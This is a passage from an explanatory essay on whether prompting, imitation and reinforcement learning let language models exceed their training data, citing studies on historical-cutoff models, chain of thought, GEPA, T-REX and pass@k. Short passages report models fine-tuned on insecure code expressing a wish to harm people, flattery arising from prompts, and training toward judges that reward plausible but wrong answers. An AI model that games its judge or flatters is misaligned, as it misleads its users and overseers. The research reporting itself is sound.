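The result depends on keeping later text out of the training data, and the filtering was imperfect. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge.

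Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how much several vintage models know about later events. They trained their own, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913, and asked all the models about 1,744 historical events that a modern model could identify. The table counts an answer as correct if it adds accurate information that was not in the question, even if the year is wrong.

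| Model | Last year of data | Parameters | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, chat version | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

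The smallest models show the least leakage, but they barely recall the events their training data should cover, so they couldn't reveal much leaked information either. talkie is the most informative case because it recalls more than half of the earlier events and fewer than one in a hundred of the later ones. When Luo and colleagues also required the correct year, its score on later events rounded to zero.

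Training data that contains history from after the cutoff doesn't necessarily contain code, but both could get in by one route that Luo and colleagues found. Library records sometimes date a journal by its first issue, so if a series began before the cutoff, its later volumes can end up in the training data. They traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to such a source. A long-running engineering journal could introduce computer programs in the same way. The programs talkie writes are simple, which is some evidence that its training data contained few or no programs, but searching the data for code would give better evidence.

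Another problem works in the opposite direction, because talkie learned from scanned pages that software had converted into text with many errors. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, for the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The gap between talkie and its twin thus reflects bad transcription as well as the absence of code.

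By current standards, talkie is not a strong model either. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday scenes continue, Luo and colleagues measured 49.8% for talkie, 48.8% for GPT-2 XL from 2019 and 65.9% for Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. Levine and colleagues were already training a model at the level of GPT-3 when they published talkie in April 2026. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. If a model of that size still only copied and adjusted its examples, it would be much stronger evidence for a ceiling than talkie is.

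### A model that had never seen a word

*Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) went further and trained a model without any human text. Each training sequence came from a new, randomly generated program with between 8 and 32 internal numbers. At every step, these numbers influence one another according to random rules, and the program converts eight of them into one of 256 symbols. Some numbers change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which links distant parts of the sequence. The model had 300 million parameters and was trained on 150 billion symbols, and no program appeared twice. It could reduce its errors only by inferring the rules behind each sequence from the beginning of that sequence.

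Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then put Wikipedia text in the prompt and measured how well the model predicted each next byte, the unit in which computers store text. Their measure, bits per byte, is 8 for a model that guesses evenly among all 256 possible bytes and lower for better predictions. In English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, this measure fell from 8 to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of context. The model's weights did not change, so it learned everything specific to these languages from the prompt.

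The same model learned to count from sequences of numerals in its prompt, including when it had to carry a digit. After 8,192 examples, it named the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. It also learned part of the pattern of the prime numbers. It learned nothing about the binary digits of π, even from a million examples, because the rule can't be seen by looking at the digits, although a short program can generate them.

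English was not among the programs that generated the training data, so the theorem about new tasks did not guarantee that a prompt could elicit it. The model succeeded because the random programs were varied enough to approximate English. In practice, whether a model can combine what it learned into something close to a task seems to matter more than whether the task was in its training data.

The model's designers chose the settings of their random programs according to how well the trained model predicted natural language, so it did receive a little information about real languages. Even after a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, it predicted Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do. It also learned only to continue text, so nobody could expect a useful answer to a question asked in English.

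### What examples tell a model

An example in a prompt can teach the model something new, or simply show which of its existing skills the user wants. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, analyse when examples succeed in doing either. Their main result, in simplified form, limits the error $\ell$ on a new prompt $z$:

$$\ell(z)\le O\big(\kappa^{L^2}\big)\,\sup_{z'\in D_0}\ell(z').$$

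Here $D_0$ is the set of prompts seen in training, and the last term is the model's worst error on them. The number $\kappa$, which is greater than 1, grows with the distance between the new prompt and those in $D_0$. $L$ measures how sharply the error can change when the prompt changes slightly, and it is large when the examples leave the task ambiguous. Because $L^2$ is an exponent, the limit soon becomes too loose to predict actual scores, so the formula is more useful for explaining what can go wrong. With $\kappa=2$ and $L=3$, the factor is already 512, before counting the constant in the $O$ term.

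Examples in a prompt can be ambiguous. If they pair Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, the rule could be capitals or largest cities, so the right answer for the United States could be Washington or New York. If they pair Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only the largest-city rule fits. Tong and colleagues tested the effect of this ambiguity using associations between countries and sports. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered 20% of questions correctly after eight ambiguous examples and 60% after eight that identified the rule. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so the better examples only clarified how to use it.

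Examples can also override what a symbol normally means. Tong and colleagues gave the same model three-digit addition problems with every plus sign replaced by a multiplication sign, though the answers were still sums. With few examples, the wrong sign strongly influenced the output, but its influence declined as the number of examples grew. When the signs varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, their influence grew with more examples. The examples can explain a consistently wrong sign because it is in effect a new notation for addition, whereas randomly varying signs have no consistent meaning to explain.

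Distance from the training data is harder to overcome with a prompt. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model on six-digit addition and tested them, along with the original, on sums of six to ten digits. The better-trained versions were clearly more accurate on six digits, but all of them fell to similarly low accuracy as the numbers got longer, even with examples in the prompt.

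The style of a question can also affect accuracy. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag scenes about timeless topics such as cooking and fishing and had a modern model rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose set before 1800. Accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0% for TypewriterLM and from 32.3% to 36.0% for GPT-1900, but fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B. It hardly changed for talkie. A general change in difficulty wouldn't by itself move the historical and modern models in opposite directions, so prompts apparently work better when they resemble the text a model learned from. This makes the few Python programs talkie wrote a little more impressive.

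Tong and colleagues conclude that examples help a model retrieve tasks from its training data, similar tasks, or combinations of these. talkie's decoding function fits this description if copying a text and changing one detail counts as a task in the old books.

### A language from a book

A prompt can also contain facts. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a model's training data would contain very little of it. The researchers gave models a word list, a few hundred translated sentences and material from a linguist's grammar, then asked them to translate new sentences.

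The chrF metric measures, from 0 to 100, how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. On this metric, the best model, Claude 2, scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

The prompt supplied the necessary Kalamang vocabulary and sentence patterns, which let the model do a task it presumably couldn't have done before. A prompt that only described an expert translator of Kalamang could not have produced these translations. The model's English and its general ability to translate came from training, and the person who studied the same book still did better.

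A grammar book explains a language's rules and gives sample sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested the two separately. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the translated sentences, and they found no evidence that the models used the explanations effectively when translating. A small conventional translation system fine-tuned on the sentence pairs did about as well as a language model given the book. Grammatical information helped with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

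A linguist who reads in a grammar book that verbs come last can use the rule in a sentence unlike any in the book. The models seem instead to have matched new sentences to the sentence pairs in their prompts. If this is typical, a user who wants a model to do something unfamiliar would do better to collect examples than to describe the rules carefully, which may add little. However, the experiments used models that are now several generations old, and later models are better at following long sets of written rules.

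### Room to reason

Some prompts change how much the model writes before it answers, without adding facts or examples of a new task. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight arithmetic problems with worked solutions in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 57%, compared with 18% when the prompt had the same type of examples but gave only the final answers.

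Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no worked solutions. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on a simpler set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase contains no arithmetic, so the ability must have come from the model. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers train current models to reason at length without being asked.

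*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) explains how intermediate steps can produce an answer that the training data didn't contain. In an invented town, for example, rain raises the river and a high river stops the ferry. Some training documents mention rain and the river, and others mention the river and the ferry, but none mentions rain and the ferry together. The river is high on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. The ferry stops on 90% of days when the river is high and 5% of other days.

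Asked directly how likely the ferry is to stop on a rainy day, a model has no examples to go on. The best it can do without connecting the facts is to give the overall frequency, which is 31% if it rains on three days out of ten. If it first writes down the state of the river, it can use what it learned from each set of documents:

$$P(\text{stop}|\text{rain})=0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.05=0.73.$$

The model doesn't have to carry out this calculation. Over many attempts, it will in 80% of cases write that the river is high, and it will continue correctly each time, so it will predict a stopped ferry in 73% of all attempts.

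Prystawski and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind exists for a simple chain of variables. They also trained small language models on samples from larger networks, where each sample showed only some of the variables. Writing out intermediate variables helped only when the samples grouped variables that strongly influence one another, not when the groups were arbitrary. Human writing mostly has the first kind of grouping, since people tend to describe related things together.

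This is also why the model of Abreu and colleagues did better on two-expert questions when it wrote down the intermediate name first.

### When the steps don't help

Step-by-step prompting works only if the model can do each step. Tong and colleagues extended their theorem to such prompts by adding up the errors of the separate steps. They tested it on seven-digit addition with a model that could reliably add numbers of up to six digits. One set of prompts broke the problem into parts the model had learned. To add 3,456,782 and 1,234,567, for example, the model could add the first six digits of each number to get 469,134, multiply by 10 to get 4,691,340, and then add 2 + 7 = 9 to get 4,691,349. Another set used intermediate steps that still required seven-digit addition.

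The first method improved accuracy substantially. The second did worse than using no steps, and got even worse with more examples. But the comparison is biased towards the first method, because the researchers had also fine-tuned the model on 500,000 problems solved that way. The results show that familiar steps help and unfamiliar ones can hurt, but not that a prompt alone could have taught the model the first method.

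In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied when step-by-step reasoning fails. They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters using a few operations, such as moving each letter along the alphabet or rotating the whole string. The training examples included the intermediate results. The models were almost perfect on problems like those in training, but accuracy fell to nearly zero on combinations of operations that the training data lacked. It also dropped when strings or chains of reasoning were longer or shorter than those in training. Fine-tuning on a small amount of the new data quickly fixed these failures.

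Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is pattern matching that depends on the training distribution. That seems right for their models. But training on only a handful of operations does little to push a model toward a general method for combining them. Petrov and colleagues also found that a network trained on four tasks involving digits could combine sorting and adding when given a suitable prefix. Large models are trained on far more varied combinations, and those released in 2026 have usually also had reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems. Zhao's experiment is best taken as showing that fluent intermediate steps don't guarantee that a model is using a general method.

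The content of the steps matters too. *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts as selectors. A model's internal state contains much more information than the model can write down, and the prompt influences which part of that information goes into the text and is available for the next step.

Suppose a model must decide whether a string of a thousand zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If it writes after each digit whether the count so far is "odd" or "even", each step is easy because it only has to combine its last word with the next digit. If it instead copies out each digit with its position, it writes just as many steps but still has the whole problem to solve at the end. The instruction "Think step by step" lets the model choose between these methods. Zhang, Cao and colleagues report that such general instructions can severely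 hinder performance, while searching for the best prompt can improve results on reasoning tasks by more than 50%.

### Letting software write the prompt

People usually find good prompts by trial and error, and software can do the same on a larger scale. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. The software runs a model on some training problems and collects its reasoning, its answers and any feedback, such as an error message or a note about a missed requirement. A language model then reads this record, describes in words what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt. The software keeps versions that do best on at least some of the problems, even if their average score is lower, and develops them further.

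The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that uses only the scores. In the first version of their paper, GEPA scored 10 percentage points higher on average across four tasks, and up to 20 points higher, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. In a later version with six tasks, the average advantage was 6 points. The tasks included answering questions from several documents, following precise instructions and rewriting requests to protect private information.

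Changing the prompt can achieve more than changing the weights, largely because a written comment carries much more information than a score. If a model searches for the wrong document, a low score indicates only that something in a long series of actions was bad. A comment can include advice to search next for whatever the first document didn't mention, and one sentence in the prompt then applies that advice to every later problem. Reinforcement learning has to find the same habit through many small changes to the weights. The comparison limited GRPO to 24,000 attempts, so it measures how quickly the two methods learn but doesn't establish how well reinforcement learning could do with more.

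The improved prompts contain information that the original prompts lacked, because they record lessons from feedback on the task. In that respect they are like the grammar book, except that software wrote them. But the lessons mostly specify which of its existing abilities the model should use next. The model still relies on its unchanged weights to search, recognise the relevant passage and write the answer.

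An average score can't fully show whether a prompt gave a model a new ability or helped it use an old one better. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems on a single attempt with the original prompt and 60% with an optimised one. If it solves 90% of them at least once in 100 attempts with the original prompt, the optimised prompt has probably made occasional successes more reliable. If instead the gain comes from problems that the model never solves in thousands of attempts with the original prompt, the optimised prompt has supplied something essential, and reading it should show whether this was a fact, a method or only a clearer statement of the task. The averages in *GEPA* can't distinguish these cases, but the advice in its prompts suggests that they mainly help the model use abilities it already has.

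## Does training on feedback lift a model past its demonstrations?

GEPA uses feedback to rewrite the prompt without changing the model's weights. Developers can also use feedback to change the weights. For that, they need only a way to tell better work from worse, which is often easier to get than examples of excellent work.

Askell and colleagues studied this approach in the same 2021 paper as their warning about prompts. They expected it to outperform imitation on some problems, especially those where quality varies by degrees. They tested only how well a model can learn to tell better outputs from worse, and did not train an assistant on those judgments.

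### Learning to compare

A preference model gives each text a score. If the better text in a training pair scores $r_{\text{good}}$ and the worse one $r_{\text{bad}}$, the loss for the pair is

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{bad}}-r_{\text{good}}}\right).$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two texts score equally, 0.05 if the better text scores three points higher, and 3.05 if it scores three points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so many pairwise comparisons can place many texts on a common scale.

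For comparison, Askell and colleagues trained other models to imitate the better text in each pair. They then compared the average probability per token that such a model gave to each of two texts, and counted the text with the higher average as the model's choice.

The preference models did far better than the imitators on three tasks where quality varies by degrees: choosing the better of two summaries, picking the most sensible continuation in HellaSwag, and deciding which of two situations is more pleasant. The two methods did about equally well on six yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a Python function passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable.

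Askell and colleagues find this fairly intuitive. When quality varies by degrees, an imitator must either learn from only the few best examples or copy many mediocre ones. A preference model can learn from mediocre examples without copying them, because even a comparison of two poor summaries contains information about what makes a summary better. When answers are either right or wrong, an imitator doesn't face this choice, because every right answer is a good example to imitate.

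The evidence for this explanation is limited. Only three of the tasks were ranked, and one of them, HellaSwag, has a single designated answer to each question. Askell and colleagues also offer another explanation for the programming result, which is that imitation was hard to beat because their models had already seen a great deal of Python. An earlier study of mathematics problems, which used thousands of times less training data, had found a clearer benefit from learning to judge.

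### Past the best demonstration

The baker from the first section shows how a ranking can lead to something better than any of its examples. Suppose the baker has only three loaves, baked for 10, 15 and 20 minutes. All three are raw, but each is better than the one before. An apprentice who copies the best loaf will keep making raw bread, but one who studies the ranking may conclude that longer baking is better and try 30 minutes, which makes good bread. By the same rule, though, 60 minutes would be better still. The three loaves fit "longer is better" and "30 minutes is best" equally well, so the result past the best example depends on how the apprentice generalises.

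Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested the idea on eight Atari video games. Their method, T-REX, started from 12 recordings of each game, made by a learning program at different stages of its training and ranked by score. They trained a network on clips from pairs of recordings, with the score hidden, to assign more total reward to the clip from the higher-scoring recording. The network's loss has the same form as the one above. A second program then played each game for 50 million frames and learned to maximise the reward the network predicted.

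T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. The table shows five of them, with the results of a method that imitates the recordings.

| Game | Best recording | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

In Breakout and Enduro, the predicted reward closely followed the real score even for play much better than any in the recordings. In Pong, the predicted reward was higher for long games, so the program learned to keep the ball going and neither won nor lost by much. In Hero, the program scored nothing. In Q*bert, its huge score came from luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the recordings contained. That success was partly luck, because the predicted reward had not extrapolated well in Q*bert.

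The program learned from the ranking which direction to go in, but it acquired its skill by playing. A prompt can also contain a ranking, such as three essays ordered from worst to best. But a prompt can't provide anything like 50 million frames of practice, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Answers that software can check

After 2021, developers made training on human comparisons a standard stage in building chat assistants. They later added large-scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as math with known answers or programming tasks with tests. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 were prominent early examples. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, so this training needs no preference model.

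In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer then gets an "advantage",

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all equal the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

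Training on feedback doesn't require a person to demonstrate a solution, so it could in principle take a model past everything people have written. But the model must first happen to produce a right answer by itself, so it is unclear whether the training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It then has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts:

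$$1-0.98^{100}\approx0.87.$$

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 60% per attempt, the user sees a large improvement, even though the model could already solve the problem before this training. Researchers therefore compare models by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, with a large $k$.

### Base models given many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with pictures in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They gave each base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning the same prompts, without worked examples, and had both attempt each problem many times.

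The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had a single attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tracked one training run, in which success on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

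Both can happen at once. For example, a model might have a 2% chance of solving each problem before training. Training could then raise this to 80% on half the problems and lower it to zero on the rest.

| | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 87% |
| After training | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning does not give models new ways of reasoning. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. They also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, although this check covered only two competition problems.

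The same paper found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems a model could solve. A Qwen model trained to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation helped here because the demonstrations came from a better reasoner. This is the opposite of what was expected in 2021, at least for small models with a strong one to copy.

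### Were the base models guessing?

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by accident. Answers on AIME, an American school mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would get 64% of the problems right at least once.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

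Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge solutions on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. If the judge is reliable, which they checked by hand, the trained model used correct reasoning to solve some problems that the base model did not.

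Rewarding right answers can improve a model's reasoning even if nobody checks the reasoning itself. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. Then 18% of all attempts are sound and right, and 8% are unsound but right by luck, so 69% of the rewarded attempts contain sound reasoning. Training on the rewarded attempts makes sound reasoning more common. The argument assumes that the model already reasons soundly some of the time, so it supports the view that training strengthens abilities the model already has.

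Later studies got mixed results. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AIME and another set of mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 percentage points, but one Qwen model gained about 14 points and a Llama model lost about 15. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's success on a single attempt by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop equals one problem in thirty, so it is weak evidence of a real loss.

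*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) helps explain the variation. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard but still within the model's reach. The formula for the advantage suggests why difficulty matters. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a right answer. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.08%, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

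Cai and colleagues tried to get around this with a few demonstrations. They found problems that a model solved only after dozens of attempts or not at all, and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Imitating a few solutions thus made some problems solvable, and feedback could then make the solutions reliable. But the new methods may have come from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model can discover them from feedback alone.

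### Familiar steps in new combinations

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a new ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a five-step problem where a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem in $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, that figure rises to 17%. Training has only improved steps the model could already do, but a user would notice that it can now solve the problem.

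To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on single operations in four unfamiliar symbol systems, one of them based on moves of a Rubik's Cube. They then gave the models problems with two to five operations. The success rate on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates for the separate steps. They call an ability new if the model fails all 128 attempts before training and succeeds reliably afterwards.

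That definition is generous for short problems. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 91% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, so Yue and colleagues could reasonably say it had the ability all along. This is harder to defend for long problems. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 30% of the time would solve the whole problem about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. The base model did assign some probability to the solution, but it does so for every possible text, including proofs that nobody has discovered.

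Other experiments looked for steps that the training data did not contain. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) and the related *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* use an artificial language in which the researchers know every rule and every kind of training example. For example, one rule might let the model replace "mn" with "K", and another "Kp" with "L". The pre-training examples apply one rule at a time, so "mnp" becomes "Kp" and then "L". After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model also wrote shortcuts, such as going straight from "mnp" to "L", and reused them on other problems.

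The trained model solved problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more attempts. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, it improved at first and then stopped improving, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, also report that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. These results are the best controlled evidence that feedback can take a model beyond its demonstrations. The shortcuts were absent from the training data, and no prompt described them.

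Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a limit to this. They gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems in which unfamiliar symbols stood for the numbers. In some, the model had to carry out a list of operations, and in others, recover the starting number from the result. They fine-tuned one version on solutions that work forwards, another on solutions that work backwards, and a third on a mixture. All three versions solved about 80% of short problems.

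They then applied reinforcement learning with longer problems. The version that could already use both methods learned which one suited each kind of problem and solved at least 95% of them. The forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%. Neither discovered the method it lacked, although using that method would have earned a large reward. A shortcut that merges two practised steps may be much easier to find than a different method. The experiment involved only one small model and at most 1,000 training steps, so longer training or a larger model might produce better results.

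### Mathematics that nobody had written

By 2026, models had gone beyond everything humans had written on some problems. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

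Another result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain systems of polynomial equations can always be reversed by other polynomials. The counterexample, found with the AI model Fable, showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

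These results meet the strictest standard in the chess example, success where every source fails. No training document could have contained the proof or the counterexample, so a model can exceed its data. It doesn't follow that the prompt caused this. A statement of the Jacobian conjecture specifies what to look for, but anyone could have given a model the same statement in 2021. The later model succeeded because of changes in the model and in how much computation it could use. If people also suggested an approach, their prompts contributed some of the mathematics, much as a grammar book contributes vocabulary.

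Automatic checking, like training, can also make a rare ability useful. If a model finds a valid counterexample once in 10,000 attempts, software can run it 10,000 times and pick out any valid ones. For problems of this kind, a high pass@k is useful in itself, and a rare ability differs from a reliable one mainly in how much computation it needs. But Tao's remark about brute force implies that the model's attempts were far better than random ones.

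Many research problems don't give such quick feedback. A model trying to invent a better way of training AI systems could measure its progress, but each experiment might take days and cost thousands of dollars, whereas checking a counterexample costs almost nothing. If only one in 10,000 of the model's ideas worked, finding it could cost tens of millions of dollars.

The published mathematical results also come from problems on which AI succeeded, so they show that models can go beyond all human text, but not how often they do.

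### What a prompt selects after training

For a base model, a prompt $C$ selects from the texts $X$ that are likely to follow it, according to $P(X|C)$. Reinforcement learning changes this. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model $p_0$, and the ideal result is then

$$p_{\text{new}}(X|C)=\frac{p_0(X|C)\,e^{\,r(C,X)/\lambda}}{Z(C)}.$$

Here $r(C,X)$ is the reward for answering $C$ with $X$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, the reward for a correct answer is 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Training multiplies the weight of correct answers by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises their probability to 75%.

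A better prompt still helps after training, but proportionally less. If it doubles the original model's success rate from 2% to 4%, it raises the trained model's rate from 75% to only 86%. This may be another reason why expert personas help current models so little.

Marks and colleagues describe the same change in their persona selection model as the refinement of one character, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. For example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes begin to express a desire to harm people, because someone who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions.

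Prompts can change the Assistant in similar ways. Marks and colleagues cite research in which the same internal patterns underlay a trait such as flattery, whether it came from a prompt or from fine-tuning. On this view, a prompt to a chat model mostly selects among versions of one character and can no longer select freely among everyone who writes on the web.

Selecting a character doesn't give a language model that character's abilities. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water. The author can invent a brilliant physicist, but the physicist will still give the wrong temperature. The persona selection model therefore explains an assistant's manner and aims better than it explains how the assistant came to prove a theorem.

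Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues collected supports their doubts about how complete this account is. In one test, a user's message says that a coin will decide between a harmless probability problem (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails), then breaks off just before the result. A pure predictor should give each outcome a probability of about one half, and across 50 versions of the test the base model typically did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had gone through further training, continued the water-supply message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. That training had affected even its predictions of what the user would write.

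Models can still behave like base models after further training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued with lines of code, as if the sentence came from a file.

Marks and colleagues also doubt that later training only draws out abilities the model already has. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Reinforcement learning can build skills without any character to draw on, since it has taken networks that started with random weights and saw no human games to superhuman strength at chess and Go. Marks and colleagues expect the view that training only draws out existing abilities to become less plausible as developers do more reinforcement learning. A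 prompt would then select more from behaviour shaped by reward and less from anything resembling human text.

### When the judge can't tell

Software can check a sum or test a program, but it can't check whether a medical explanation is sound or a policy is wise. For such tasks, developers rely on human judgments or on preference models trained on them, so a model can improve only in ways that its human raters or preference model can detect.

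In 2021, Askell and colleagues had contractors compare answers from prompted models of different sizes and choose the more helpful and honest one. The models' ratings rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed at 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the plateau on the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on those contractors' feedback would have done little to make it more like the larger one.

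A judge's errors do the most harm when training pushes the model hard toward high scores. In the programming experiment, Askell and colleagues had preference models choose the best of up to 100 programs. For some models, the chance of choosing a correct program fell as the number of candidates grew, when it should have risen. Larger sets contained more wrong programs that happened to score well.

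Random mistakes by judges are less serious than mistakes most judges share, because random ones partly cancel out, as they do when chess players vote. Brown and colleagues paid people to rank pairs of recordings, and they ranked 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. Trained on these rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrations in five of eight games.

Suppose a model gives a sound answer to a hard question 20% of the time, a plausible but wrong answer 30% of the time, and an obviously wrong answer the rest of the time. A judge who can't tell sound answers from plausible ones will accept half of all the answers. If training removes the answers the judge rejects and keeps the ratio of sound to plausible answers the same, the judge will accept every answer, but only 40% will be sound. Further training on the same judgments can't raise that share, and will lower it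 if the plausible answers are also more confident or better written.

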